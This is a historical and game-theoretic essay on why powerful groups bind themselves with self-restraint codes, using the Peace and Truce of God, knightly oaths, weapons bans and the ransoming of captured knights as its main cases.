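# Why Powerful Groups Restrain Themselves, from Medieval Knights to AI Companies

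## Why a powerful group would bind itself

A self-restraint code is a rule that a group's own members write, swear to or enforce to limit their harmful conduct. Such codes appear in very different periods and trades. Medieval knights spared captives of their own rank, and privateers (private warships with a government licence to seize enemy merchant ships) released some of the ships they captured for ransom. Gentlemen agreed on rules for pistol duels. Manufacturers have drawn up safety codes for their own plants, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published limits on their own conduct.

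The people who accepted these limits were often the people best able to do the harm, and in many cases no one could force them to accept. It is harder to explain why the strong would agree to a rule against violence, or even write one, than why the weak would want it. Economists and game theorists answer that the rule can benefit the people it binds. An older answer is that some people hold back because they fear God, or because they think the act is wrong or beneath them. The two answers lead to different expectations about whom a code will protect and when people will break it.

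### Five ways restraint can pay

Attackers also lose from violence. Leeson and Nowrasteh, in *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?*, identify three costs of plunder: what the attacker spends on the attack, what the victim spends on defence, and what the two destroy in the fight. All three reduce the plunderer's gain, since he cannot steal money his victim has spent on guns or cargo that has sunk. He therefore benefits from a bargain in which the victim surrenders without fighting and keeps part of the goods. The victim is worse off than if nobody had attacked him, but better off than after a battle. Leeson and Nowrasteh add that such a bargain requires low negotiating costs, agreement about who is stronger, and some reason for each side to expect the other to keep its word. The last condition is usually the hardest to meet, and much of the theory of self-restraint deals with it.

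**Mutual restraint** means that each party holds back because the others do and would retaliate if it didn't. In the 1860s Russia developed an exploding rifle bullet. According to the reference site Crimes of War, it was reluctant to give the bullet up unless its potential enemies did the same, so it called an international conference at St Petersburg in 1868.

A **credible commitment** is a promise that others can believe because the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him with a loss, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase.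 By giving up some of his freedom, he has shown the seller that he won't go above $16,000. Schelling also noted that the seller may pay the third party to release the buyer, so the penalty works only if the third party refuses.

The same reasoning applies to promises to do no harm. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) observed that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which lets them borrow or sign contracts with people they might later injure. He also described a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence. Both want the deal, but it may still fail because the prisoner has no way to make his promise binding. Where no court will enforce a promise, a party can pledge its reputation, but Schelling held that outsiders must be able to see both the promise and the outcome.

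The standard historical example is the English crown after the revolution of 1688. William III and Mary II accepted more constraints from Parliament than earlier monarchs had, and Quinn, in *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, holds that this made the government's promises more credible. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the new institutions let the government commit itself to respecting property, and that the winners designed them to protect their own wealth from confiscation. How quickly lenders were persuaded is disputed. Sussman and Yafeh, in a later paper also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high, and even rose, in the decades after 1688. If they are right, limiting the king's power was not enough alone to convince lenders.

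**Pre-emption** means adopting a mild rule to avoid a stricter one imposed by the state. An industry that learns of a draft law on plant inspections might write its own inspection code and ask the legislature to wait and see how it works. Because the threat of the law motivates the code, the members' interest in it should weaken once the threat recedes.

**Exclusion** means using a rule to shut out rivals or raise their costs. For example, large firms that already treat their waste may agree on a treatment standard that small competitors cannot afford. The large firms do cooperate with each other, but as game-theory course notes from UC San Diego point out, cooperation need not be benign, since two parties can cooperate to plunder a third.

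**Signalling** means accepting a burdensome rule to show a quality that others cannot observe directly. In Schelling's example of proof, a business shows its true income by opening its books to a reputable auditor, which a business with false accounts cannot do. Signalling works only if the rule is harder on those who lack the quality. Suppose that public trust is worth 5 to any factory owner, and that outside inspection costs the owner of a sound plant 2 but the owner of a dangerous plant 10 in repairs and fines. Only the owner of the sound plant will invite the inspectors, so the public can infer from the invitation that the plant is sound. If the inspectors are lenient and the cost is 2 for everybody, both owners will invite them and the public will learn nothing.

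A group may adopt a code for several of these reasons at once, or adopt it for one reason and keep it for another. For example, a standard that honest firms adopt as a signal may later help them keep newcomers out.

### The repeated dilemma

Mutual restraint is the mechanism that needs the least from outside, since no court, auditor or legislature has to take part. It also has an exact model. In the prisoner's dilemma two parties choose, without being able to bind each other, whether to hold back or to cheat. The usual letters for the four payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), are these:

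- T, the temptation: what a party gets by cheating while the other holds back
- R, the reward: what each gets when both hold back
- P, the punishment: what each gets when neither does
- S, the sucker's payoff: what a party gets by holding back while the other cheats

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains most by cheating while the other cooperates (T), less if both cooperate (R), less still if both cheat (P), and least by cooperating while the other cheats (S). If the parties meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

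Repetition can change this. Let d be the weight that a party puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth d today, a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth d², and so on. Suppose that both sides hold back until somebody cheats, and that after any cheating neither holds back again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A party that keeps to the rule receives

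R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A party that cheats receives T once and P ever after:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d).

Keeping to the rule is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. If we multiply both by (1 − d) and rearrange, the condition becomes

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the gain from cheating in the round when it happens. The denominator is that gain plus the amount lost in each later round, R − P. *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the example of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The threshold is then 2/4, or 0.5, so restraint is the better choice for anyone who cares about tomorrow at least half as much as about today. The threshold rises to 7/9 when they raise T to 10, and with T = 20 it is 17/19, or about 0.89.

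S matters even though it does not appear in the formula. If T = 20 and S = 0, two parties could take turns cheating each other and average 10 a round, far more than the 3 they get from steady restraint, and the model would no longer describe a case for holding back. Setting S at −15 lowers that average to 2.5, so steady restraint gives both parties more than taking turns.

So far the victim has noticed at once. Suppose instead that a cheater collects T for k rounds before the other side finds out. The same algebra gives

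dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the original payoffs and k = 4, d⁴ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.84. If the prize is also 20, d must be at least about 0.97.

These values of d can be read as interest rates. A party that discounts the future at a rate r per round has d = 1 / (1 + r), so each threshold gives the highest r at which restraint is still worthwhile.

| Prize for cheating (T) | Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which restraint pays | Highest discount rate per round |
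|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.97 | 3% |

When the prize for cheating is small and cheating is discovered quickly, even a rather impatient party will keep the rule. As the prize grows or cheating becomes easier to hide, restraint is worthwhile only for parties with a great deal of patience and a secure future. When the prize is large and cheating is also easy to hide, very few parties will find restraint worthwhile. If one successful breach would settle the contest for good, the victim could no longer punish the cheater, so the threat of punishment would give no reason to keep the rule.

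The weight d can also stand for the chance that there will be another round, which matters for groups that face danger. Read this way, a threshold of 0.5 is an even chance of meeting again, and a threshold of 0.97 is near certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the claim that people are more courteous in a village than in a metropolis because they expect to see each other again. By the same logic, a knight who expects to fight the same families for twenty years has more reason to restrain himself than a raider passing through.

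### What the threshold leaves out

The simple formula assumes that punishment lasts forever. People seldom punish like that, partly because punishing also hurts the punisher. In Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a course chapter with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, permanent punishment again gives a threshold of 0.5. If the injured side retaliates for only three rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.54, and for only two rounds, to about 0.62. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give the same figures, because in both games one round of cheating gains exactly what one round of punishment takes away. With a prize of 20, cheating gains 17 and each round of punishment takes away only 2, so punishment must last at least nine rounds to deter even a party of unlimited patience.

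A different problem arises when both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, because no round follows it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not always behave this way. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. In theory, the players should have cheated in every round, but they did not. The mathematician John Nash objected that nobody can reason backwards through a hundred moves. Even so, a party that believes its last round is near, because it is losing a war or going bankrupt, has a clear motive to break the rules it used to keep.

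When parties value the future differently, grim trigger holds only if every one of them is above the threshold, whatever the group's average patience (Maor, 2010, *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*). One impatient member can therefore undo an arrangement among patient ones. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose that n firms share a market equally at a high price, and that any one of them can take the whole market for a single round by undercutting, after which a price war leaves them all with nothing. Each firm will keep to the price only if its discount factor d is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Newcomers who never joined the agreement weaken it further by reducing the future profits that the members were protecting. A member may also free ride, benefiting from the group's good name without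 following its rules, and the others may not be able to identify it.

Even when every condition holds, the model shows only that restraint is possible. Permanent mutual cheating is also stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to stop, and so are many mixtures of restraint and cheating. The pattern a group settles into may depend on custom, leadership, or a public occasion, such as a council or treaty conference, where everyone learns what everyone else has agreed to. A written code can matter here, even if it adds no penalty, because it defines what counts as cheating.

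### Faith, conscience, honour and force

The people who swore to these codes did not usually talk about payoffs. Some swore on relics and believed that God would punish perjury. Some thought certain acts were wrong whether or not anyone would ever know. Honour was a third motive, and it combined self-interest with principle. A man of honour would bear a real loss, even risk his life in a duel, but he did so largely in front of his equals, whose good opinion was worth having. In other cases, an outside power may have restrained the group. Governments required privateers' owners to post a bond before their ships sailed, as Leeson and Nowrasteh describe, and the owners could forfeit it if the crew mistreated prisoners. A captain may therefore have treated his prisoners well because of the bond.

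A rough way to tell interest from conviction is to look at whom a rule protects. If self-interest explains the rule, members will spare only those who can pay them, trade with them or hit back, because sparing anyone else brings no benefit. If conviction explains it, their restraint should also protect strangers, the poor and the defenceless. If outside force explains it, their conduct should change when the enforcer is absent or loses power.

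The St Petersburg conference of 1868 shows how the test works and how quickly it runs into problems. The preamble of the resulting treaty, in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, appeals to "the requirements of humanity". But the operative clause, as quoted by Finabel (2026), a body for cooperation between European armies, has the parties give up explosive and incendiary projectiles under 400 grammes only "in case of war among themselves". The treaty did not protect a soldier whose government had not signed, though he would suffer just as much, so by the test this restraint looks like self-interest.

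British practice in the colonies seems to point the same way, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Finabel (2026), in a companion piece, describes the British use of expanding "dumdum" bullets in colonial campaigns, including at Omdurman in Sudan, and the large, torn wounds they made. The British broke no promise at Omdurman, because the 1868 treaty dealt with bullets that explode or burn, and states did not ban expanding ones until 1899, the year after the battle. Still, the episode shows that a government which had accepted the language of humanity in one treaty did not apply the principle to people with no means of retaliating.

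Russia's own reasons for wanting the treaty were both moral and strategic. According to an introduction to the treaty on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the Russian government considered the modified bullet inhuman and was unwilling either to use it or to let another country take advantage of it.

Mixed motives of this kind make the test less reliable in both directions. Restraint towards people who cannot pay or retaliate may still serve a group's interests if somebody else is watching. A commander may spare a poor village so that the next town will open its gates, and a landlord may protect peasants from his neighbour's men to secure his rents. Conviction also has limits. The St Petersburg preamble refers to war "between civilized nations", and a man may sincerely believe that he owes mercy only to fellow Christians or fellow gentlemen. His beliefs then explain why he shows no restraint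 towards others, even though he may also have no interest in sparing them.

Belief can also make a bargain possible. Schelling imagined a society in which some people belong to a cult that regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Only those members can make promises that others will rely on. Similarly, a knight whose enemies know that he fears damnation for breaking an oath may get better terms than a cynic would. This advantage depends on his faith being real, or at least looking real. The knight himself might not be able to tell whether he keeps his word from piety or from self-interest.

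The codes that survive are a biased sample. People may found codes for all sorts of reasons, but codes that burden their members too much are likely to disappear, so those that remain will tend to be the ones that benefited their members. A historian who finds that a lasting code served its members' interests has learned why it lasted, but perhaps little about why anyone first proposed it.

The most informative cases are therefore those where the benefit of restraint changed but the professed belief did not. If pious men who used to spare captives start killing them once they are no longer worth money, their earlier restraint was probably mainly self-interest. Conviction is the better explanation if they keep sparing captives at a loss when nobody can force them to.

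## Church councils and sworn peaces, 989 to the thirteenth century

The Peace of God and the Truce of God were rules that French bishops pressed fighting men to accept from the late tenth century onward. The Peace protected churches, unarmed clergy and peasants' animals at all times, and later also merchants, pilgrims and women. The Truce forbade all fighting on certain days. Both began in the western part of Charlemagne's former empire, where the king had little power and the lords of single castles fought private wars.

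### Charroux and the Truce of God

On 1 June 989 Gunbald, archbishop of Bordeaux, met the bishops of his province at the abbey of Charroux, near Poitiers. They issued three canons, or church rules, which the Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Peace of God* (1996) gives in English. The first laid an anathema, a solemn curse, on anyone who broke into or robbed a church. The second did the same to anyone who robbed a peasant or other poor person of a sheep, ox, ass, cow, goat or pig. The third excommunicated anyone who attacked, seized or beat a clergyman who was not carrying a shield, sword, coat of mail or helmet. An offender could escape any of these penalties by making amends to the person he had wronged. A man who had beaten a priest could also escape if the bishop found that the priest had brought it on himself.

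These rules were narrow and did not forbid war, or even burning a peasant's house. The council's patron was William IV, duke of Aquitaine, who was too weak to stop his lords' private wars on his own. The bishops reportedly owed their positions to him.

The Peace left armed men free to kill each other. In 1027 a council at Toulouges, near the Pyrenees, began to limit this fighting, and later councils forbade it on more days. Ott (2008), in *The Peace-Pact of Drogo, bishop of Thérouanne, and Baldwin, Count of Flanders*, translates a fully developed truce from the mid-eleventh century. It ran every week from sunset on Wednesday to sunrise on Monday, and without a break from Advent to mid-January, from the start of Lent to a week after Easter, and from the Rogation days in spring to a week after Pentecost. A knight who kept it could fight only on Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays outside those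 periods, or roughly eighty to a hundred days a year.

The truce at Thérouanne carried heavy penalties. Anyone who killed, wounded or plundered during it had to make amends and then accept thirty years of penance and exile. A thief had to return the goods and do seven years' penance. Those who refused faced excommunication, and so did anyone who dealt with them except to urge them to repent. A man who denied the charge had to swear an oath and carry a red-hot iron, and the state of his hand three days later decided the case. But the count of Flanders, who issued the truce jointly with the bishop, could still ride to war on the forbidden days.

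### What a knight swore at Beauvais

Around 1023 the bishops of Beauvais and Soissons proposed an oath to the lords of their neighbourhood and submitted it to King Robert II. The French text in *Serment de paix à Beauvais*, after Pfister (1885), has the knight promise the following:

- **Churches.** He will not break into them.
- **Clergy.** He will not attack clerics or monks who carry no weapons, or their unarmed companions, unless he has a complaint against them or they fail to make amends for a wrong within fifteen days.
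- **Livestock.** He will not take oxen, cows or pigs, or seize horses and mules at pasture. He may kill peasants' animals to feed himself and his men.
- **Working people.** He will not seize peasants, servants or merchants, take their money, make them pay for their release, or whip them to get their food.
- **Houses, vines and mills.** He will not destroy or burn houses, or cut, uproot or harvest other people's vines on the pretext of war. He will not destroy mills or take the grain in them, except on his own land or on a military expedition.
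- **Travellers.** He will not attack merchants or pilgrims or take their goods, unless they are at fault.
- **Women.** He will not attack noble ladies or their escorts, and he will treat widows and nuns in the same way.

The last clauses of the oath limit these promises considerably. They do not apply on the knight's own lands, or when he is building or besieging a castle, riding on an expedition, or serving in the army of the king or the bishops. In fuller versions of the oath, he may also burn a house if he finds an enemy horseman or a thief inside. Since a besieging force fed itself from the surrounding country, these exceptions covered much of ordinary warfare.

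The knight also swore to keep the peace only towards those who had sworn it and kept it towards him. This is almost purely mutual restraint. Peasants did not have to swear for the rule to cover them, but their safety apparently depended on whether their lord had sworn. The oath did not protect a knight's own peasants from him. Judged by whom it protected, the Beauvais oath looks largely like a bargain between landowners not to ruin each other's incomes. The clauses on pilgrims, widows and nuns fit that reading less well, because many of these people had little to offer a knight in return.

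### Who gained, and who started it

Churches had the most obvious interest in peace, because they owned a lot of land but had no large armies. *The Peace of God and its legal practice in the Eleventh Century* (Gergen 2002) describes how the abbey of Charroux recovered property. In 1047 a count of Auvergne returned several churches and lands to the abbey and confessed his own fault and that of his forefathers. Around 1050 Audebert de Rochemeaux, whose family's castle stood nearby, gave back property and accepted excommunication if he broke his word. Yet in 1103 Bertrand of Rochemeaux, from the same family, admitted to robbery, pillage and murder and restored what his ancestors had taken. The abbey was evidently better at recovering its property than at preventing attacks. None of these charters cites the canons of 989, so Gergen infers the canons' influence from the place, the bishops present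 and the similarity of the offences.

Dukes and counts wanted help against their own castellans, the men who held castles for them. Castles multiplied in Aquitaine in the early eleventh century, and the castellans tended to disobey as soon as the duke wasn't watching. A truce that barred everyone but the count from campaigning gave him an advantage over such men for most of the year.

Knights had both worldly and religious reasons to swear the oath. A neighbour who kept it would leave their peasants and mills alone, and swearing it let them present themselves as protectors of the weak. The councils also offered remission of sins, and priests at Thérouanne had orders to bless those who kept the truce and curse those who broke it. Gergen describes a later count of La Marche, also called Audebert, who, while grieving for his son, gave up vineyards and exactions he had taken from Charroux. Nothing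 in his material position seems to have changed, so faith explains the timing better than profit does. However, the monks who benefited wrote the record, and they had good reason to describe a settlement as repentance.

Commoners, who stood to keep their animals, came to the councils in large numbers. Letaldus of Micy's *The Journey of the Body of St. Junianus* describes how the monks of Nouaillé took their saint's remains to the council of Charroux. Other communities also brought relics, and crowds came from Poitou and the Limousin. First Things' *Peace of God, Truce of God* quotes the historians Thomas Head and Richard Landes, who describe warriors swearing in open fields surrounded by clergy, saints' relics and their social inferiors. Swearing in public may have made the oaths easier to believe, because a lord who had sworn in front of his own district could not easily deny it, and he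 would have thought the saint had witnessed it too.

Historians disagree about how much the crowds mattered. Gergen sorts the views into three schools:

1. The oldest, which includes Achille Luchaire, accepts the monk Raoul Glaber's picture of unbearable violence and sees the Church replacing a state that had disappeared.
2. Another treats the Peace as an effort to rebuild public order. For Georges Duby, it redefined the relations between those who fought, those who prayed and those who worked. Some historians add that lay people took the initiative in a religious mass movement.
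3. The most recent, led by Dominique Barthélemy, finds little new in the Peace. Bishops had long held peace councils and displayed relics, and he sees novelty only in the ceremonies of cursing and the new spiritual rewards. He also rejects the idea of a social collapse around the year 1000.

The evidence for popular initiative is thin. Much of it comes from Glaber and from another monk, Ademar of Chabannes, who seems to have invented much of his account of the peace councils at Limoges. The surviving rules also come from bishops and princes, and the exemptions for a count's campaigns or a lord's own land are hard to explain as popular demands. But a bishop without soldiers needed the crowd, because excommunication hurts only if neighbours act on it. Most plausibly, bishops and princes wrote the Peace and commoners helped enforce it. Gergen argues that the Peace was more than ceremony, since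 bishops were still citing it in disputes a century later.

### Punishing those who broke the peace

Lambert, bishop of Arras, could quickly excommunicate people who broke the peace, but he needed Countess Clementia of Flanders to recover stolen property by force. Around 1100 an official in Flanders robbed some pilgrims on their way home from Rome. Lambert excommunicated him, then wrote to the countess asking her to deal with him according to the peace and make him return the goods. If the official did not return them, Lambert would put the whole castle under a church ban. When a castellan named Gonfrid de Lens took goods from people sheltering in a churchyard, Lambert gave him fifteen days to return them or be excommunicated.

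A few cases from Béziers in the south suggest that wealthy offenders could buy their way out of punishment. Gergen reports that a man named Pierre Riculf confessed to a murder on a Friday in Advent, when the truce was in force. The cathedral's canons (its clergy) sentenced him to seven years' exile, then pardoned him after he gave some of his land to a religious house. The Church thus both judged the case and received the payment, which gave churchmen a reason to pursue breaches but also made a breach more affordable for a landowner than for a poor man.

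Excommunicating a determined lord could make things worse. Ott recounts that the bishop of Cambrai excommunicated Walter, castellan of Lens, for refusing to observe a peace pact sworn at Douai. In 1041 assassins killed Walter while he prayed in Cambrai cathedral. The bishop refused to bury him in the diocese, the count of Flanders protested, and Walter's widow attacked the lands of Cambrai. They eventually agreed to bury him at an abbey elsewhere.

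The other method was armed force. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Efforts to Contain Violence*, local knights and nobles swore over relics to uphold the truce and fight anyone who broke it. Archbishop Aimon of Bourges went much further in 1038, when he made all men of fifteen and over in his diocese swear to take up arms against violators. Andrew of Fleury, a monk who wrote within five years of these events, reports in *The Peace League of Bourges* that an army made up mainly of clergy and peasants set out to attack the castles of lords who resisted. It burned one castle, at Bengy, with men and women inside. Odo of Déols, a lord who had held out against the league, then destroyed the army near the river Cher, and hundreds of clerics reportedly died. Andrew blamed the disaster on ambition.

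The Bourges league lacked the mutual restraint that had made the Beauvais oath workable. Knights at Beauvais promised to restrain themselves towards other knights who did the same, but the archbishop at Bourges raised an army of people whom knights normally ruled. A lord who submitted to it risked losing much more than the right to raid his neighbours. A similar league ended in a similar way in the 1180s. A carpenter named Durand founded the Capuciati, or white hoods, at Le Puy in 1182, and they helped the royal army defeat marauding mercenaries the next year. When they turned against nobles, the nobles apparently used mercenaries to destroy them. A hostile churchman complained that the members had lost all fear of their superiors and claimed a freedom that went back to Adam and Eve.

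### The weapons ban of 1139

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a general council of the Church in Rome, tried to restrict weapons as well as the days on which people could fight and whom they could attack. Its twenty-ninth canon forbids, under anathema, "that deadly art, hateful to God, of crossbowmen and archers" against Christians and Catholics. The canon covers ordinary bows too, though popular histories often describe it as a ban on the crossbow alone. It does not forbid shooting at Muslims and pagans. Some historians doubt that it concerned warfare at all and suggest that the council meant shooting contests, since another of its canons condemned tournaments.

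If the council did mean to change warfare, it failed. Christian rulers went on hiring crossbowmen and using them against one another. Richard I of England employed them throughout his reign and died in 1199 from a crossbow wound he received at a siege in the Limousin. Pope Gregory IX included the canon in his official collection of Church law in 1234, but armies did not give up the weapon. Any prince who complied alone would have faced enemies who still had archers, and the canon gave him no assurance that they would disarm too. The canon itself does not support some modern writers' explanation that knights were trying to ban a weapon with which a commoner could kill them. Churchmen wrote the canon and gave no such reason, and the princes and nobles who supposedly stood to gain kept paying for crossbowmen.

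### Rulers take over

A strong enough prince could enforce a peace that the bishops could not. Normandy had at first declined the Peace on the ground that its duke already kept order. In 1047, after Duke William (later William the Conqueror) defeated a rebellion, a council at Caen proclaimed the Truce of God but exempted the duke and the king of France. In 1091 William's sons Robert and William Rufus had the bishops and barons write down the customs their father had enforced. Under these customs, nobody in Normandy could take a man prisoner or ransom him in a private war, or carry off money, arms or horses from the fighting. Nobody could build a castle, or dig a ditch so deep that a man at the bottom needed a step to throw the earth out. Anyone who held a castle had to surrender it to the duke on demand.

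The bishops had listed forbidden days and victims, while these customs let the duke take away the profit and fortifications of private war. Strickland (2001), in *Killing or Clemency*, finds that ransoming captured knights was widespread among the Normans, so the ban on ransom would have cost a successful fighter real income. A duke who could take over any castle also had less need to trust its owner's oath. But the rules depended on the duke who enforced them. Private war had returned to Normandy under Robert, and the record of 1091 describes what his father had been able to impose.

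German rulers combined oath and command in the Landfrieden, or land-peaces, in which the lords of a territory gave up using force to pursue their claims. Emperor Henry IV proclaimed a truce of God at Mainz in 1085, and in 1103 he and his princes swore a peace for four years. The 1103 peace protected clergy, merchants, women and Jews, and an offender could lose his eyes or a hand. It still allowed feuds, so a man who met his enemy on the road could attack him, but had to leave him alone if the enemy fled into a house. Frederick Barbarossa extended a peace to the whole empire in 1152, and from 1186 a lord had to announce a feud by letter three days in advance.

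The princes' oaths became less important as the courts grew. In 1235 Emperor Frederick II issued a peace at Mainz that had no end date and read more like a law than an alliance. It required an injured man to take his complaint to a judge before seeking revenge, and it created a chief justice to hear cases at the emperor's court. The empire did not outlaw feuds altogether until 1495, when it also gained a permanent imperial court. In France, Louis IX forbade all private war in January 1258, along with arson and attacks on carts and ploughmen. He acted on his authority as king, without asking the nobles to swear. To punish offenders, he relied on a royal officer and the bishop-elect of Le Puy, where Durand had founded his league seventy-six years earlier.

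## Why knights spared knights, 1000 to 1415

The Norman customs of 1091 forbade men to take prisoners for ransom in private wars, a sign that the practice had become common and profitable. When rulers went to war, their knights usually tried to capture enemy knights alive and release them for money. This practice lasted about four centuries, though it never protected everyone on the battlefield and sometimes broke down completely.

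### Stamford Bridge and Brémule

On 25 September 1066 King Harold II of England surprised a Norwegian army at Stamford Bridge in Yorkshire. The English killed the Norwegian king, Harald Hardrada, and his ally Tostig, who was Harold's brother, and destroyed most of their army. Harold gave quarter to a reserve force that had missed the main battle, but the Norwegians had arrived in about 300 ships and the survivors needed only 24 to go home. Strickland points out that there is no record of prisoners or ransom.

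On 20 August 1119, Henry I of England and 500 knights fought Louis VI of France and 400 knights at Brémule, a plain in Normandy. The fullest account is *Battle of Bremule (1119)*, a passage from the history Orderic Vitalis wrote as a monk in a Norman abbey. The French charged in disorder. Eighty knights under William Crispin, a Norman who had joined Louis, led the attack, but Henry's men killed their horses and surrounded them. Louis fled, and Henry's men captured 140 knights. Orderic heard that only three of the 900 or so knights had died.

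He explained that the knights wore mail, feared God, and felt a fellowship in arms, so they preferred capturing fugitives to killing them. But the fighting he describes was rougher than this suggests. Crispin, already surrounded, struck King Henry on the head with his sword, and only the collar of Henry's mail coat saved the king. Henry's friends would have killed Crispin if a knight named Roger had not thrown himself across the fallen man and taken him prisoner.

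Strickland is cautious about the explanation. Orderic was a monk who wanted to show that Henry's wars met St Augustine's standard of a just war, in which soldiers fight without hatred. He therefore does not mention ransom at Brémule, although he often reports it elsewhere. Money still appears in the story. Henry bought Louis's standard for twenty silver marks from the knight who had captured it. A peasant guided the lost French king to safety for a reward, then cursed his own stupidity when he realised whom he had let go.

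Brémule was also exceptional. Strickland notes that considerably more men could die in much smaller fights between the French and the Normans. Henry's soldiers may have aimed at the horses rather than the riders, as his archers did on orders at Bourgthéroulde in 1124, when they helped capture a rebel force without any deaths. Comparing Brémule with Stamford Bridge is also not quite fair, because Harold was fighting invaders who wanted his kingdom, while some of the men at Brémule were vassals of both kings.

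After a battle on the river Trent in 679, a Northumbrian nobleman called Imma told his Mercian captors that he was a peasant who had only brought food to the army, but his bearing revealed his rank. His captor, who had lost kinsmen in the battle, told Imma that he deserved to die, but kept an earlier promise to spare him and sold him to a slave trader. Imma had hidden his rank because it put him in danger. Among the Anglo-Saxons, a nobleman's value lay mainly in the compensation his killer owed his family, and much less in the ransom they would pay for him.

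A knight in Imma's position four centuries later would have wanted his captors to know who he was. Gillingham (2014) writes in *French chivalry in twelfth-century Britain?* that very few noble knights died in battle on English soil in the two centuries after the Norman Conquest. He cites the battles of the Standard in 1138, Lincoln in 1141 and 1217, Alnwick in 1174 and Lewes in 1264.

### What a living prisoner was worth

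The economists Frey and Buhofer (1988), in *Prisoners and Property Rights*, argued that the treatment of prisoners depended on who owned them. As Leeson and Nowrasteh summarise the argument, aggressors with property rights in their victims have strong incentives to treat them well. If a captive dies, his owner loses the ransom.

Under late medieval custom, a warrior who captured an enemy acquired a personal right over him, according to a history of prisoner releases on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog. The ransom belonged in principle to the captor, not to the king or commander he served.

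A captor who expects to lose his prisoners has less reason to keep them alive. Around the year 1000 Hugh of Lusignan, a lord in western France, drew up a list of complaints against his own lord, Duke William of Aquitaine. One was that he could have made 4,000 solidi (each worth twelve silver pennies) from knights he had captured from Geoffrey of Thouars, but the duke had taken them. Hugh had reason to exaggerate, but his complaint shows that a lord of his time could think of captured knights as income, and that a superior could take this income away. Kings in the Hundred Years War between England and France (1337–1453) also took over important captives, but they generally compensated the captors.

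A captor who thinks only of money will spare a prisoner if

s × p × R − g > k,

where R is the ransom, p the chance that it is paid, s the share the captor keeps, g the cost of guarding and feeding the prisoner, and k what the captor himself gains from the man's death. Suppose that a knight's ransom is £120, that the chance of payment is three in four, that the captor's commander takes a third, and that guarding costs £15. The captor can expect ⅔ × ¾ × £120 − £15, or £45.

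Killing the knight would also have some value, because he could not fight again. Suppose that this is worth £60 to the army, and that the commander cares about the whole army. The captor is one soldier among many and gets perhaps £5 of the benefit, so he will spare the knight for the ransom. The commander, however, would gain £60 from the death and expects only £30 from the ransom.

| Prisoner (invented figures) | Captor's gain from ransom | Captor's gain from killing | Commander's gain from ransom | Commander's gain from killing |
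|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, battle won | £45 | £5 | £30 | £60 |
| Knight, battle in doubt | £9 | £5 | £12 | £60 |
| Poor foot soldier | −£1 | about £0 | £0.50 | £2 |

In the second row, the chance of payment falls to three in ten because the enemy may win and free the prisoner. The captor still prefers the ransom, while his commander still wants the prisoner dead. In the third row, the ransom is £3, the chance of payment is one in two, and guarding costs £2, so the captor would lose money by keeping the prisoner. He might release him or kill him to avoid meeting him again, and the prospect of ransom gives him no reason to choose mercy.

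Real commanders saw the same conflict and commonly forbade their men to take prisoners while a battle was undecided. They also had a practical reason, since a soldier leading a captive to the rear was no longer fighting.

### Castles, parole and reputation

Strickland argues that ransom spread in northern France around the year 1000 because the large plundering campaigns of Charlemagne's successors had ended and lords now fought small wars against neighbours who shared their religion and language. Christians there had also largely stopped enslaving each other. Lords needed money to build castles and pay garrisons, and a captured knight brought in more than a captured peasant. Some historians believe the change came much later, when crusaders adopted ransoming from their Muslim enemies after Saladin captured most of the crusader kingdom's army at Hattin in 1187. Strickland rejects this view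 and doubts the reports of earlier massacres on which it relies.

Castles also made a captured lord more valuable alive. They were hard to storm, but a captured lord could order his men to open the gates. In 1044 Geoffrey Martel, count of Anjou, captured Theobald III of Blois-Chartres in battle. Geoffrey freed him and his nobles in exchange for the castles of Chinon and Langeais and the city of Tours.

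A captor who owned his prisoner had a reason to keep him alive, but the same bargaining could also give him a reason to be cruel. Count William VI of Aquitaine, whom Geoffrey had captured in 1033, gave up several fortresses and died shortly after his release. Strickland suspects that Geoffrey had mistreated him. During the English civil war under King Stephen (1135–1154), captors threatened to hang lords who would not hand over their castles.

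Parole, or release on a sworn promise, removed most of the cost of guarding a prisoner and let him go home to raise the money. In the example above, parole saves the captor £15, so he would be no worse off even if the chance of payment fell from 75 to about 56 per cent. Payment then depended on the prisoner keeping his word. In 1098 King William Rufus of England entered the castle of Ballon in Maine, where prisoners called out to him to free them, and he ordered their release on parole. When his advisers warned that the men might escape, he answered that he could not believe a knight would break his word, because such a man would be "despised forever as an outlaw".

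This story comes from Orderic, who admired knightly manners, and Rufus may not have used these words. But its reasoning is the same as in Schelling's account of a promise backed by reputation. Other knights would hear about both the promise and the breach, so a man who broke his parole would find it harder to get parole again, or to find allies and companions who trusted him.

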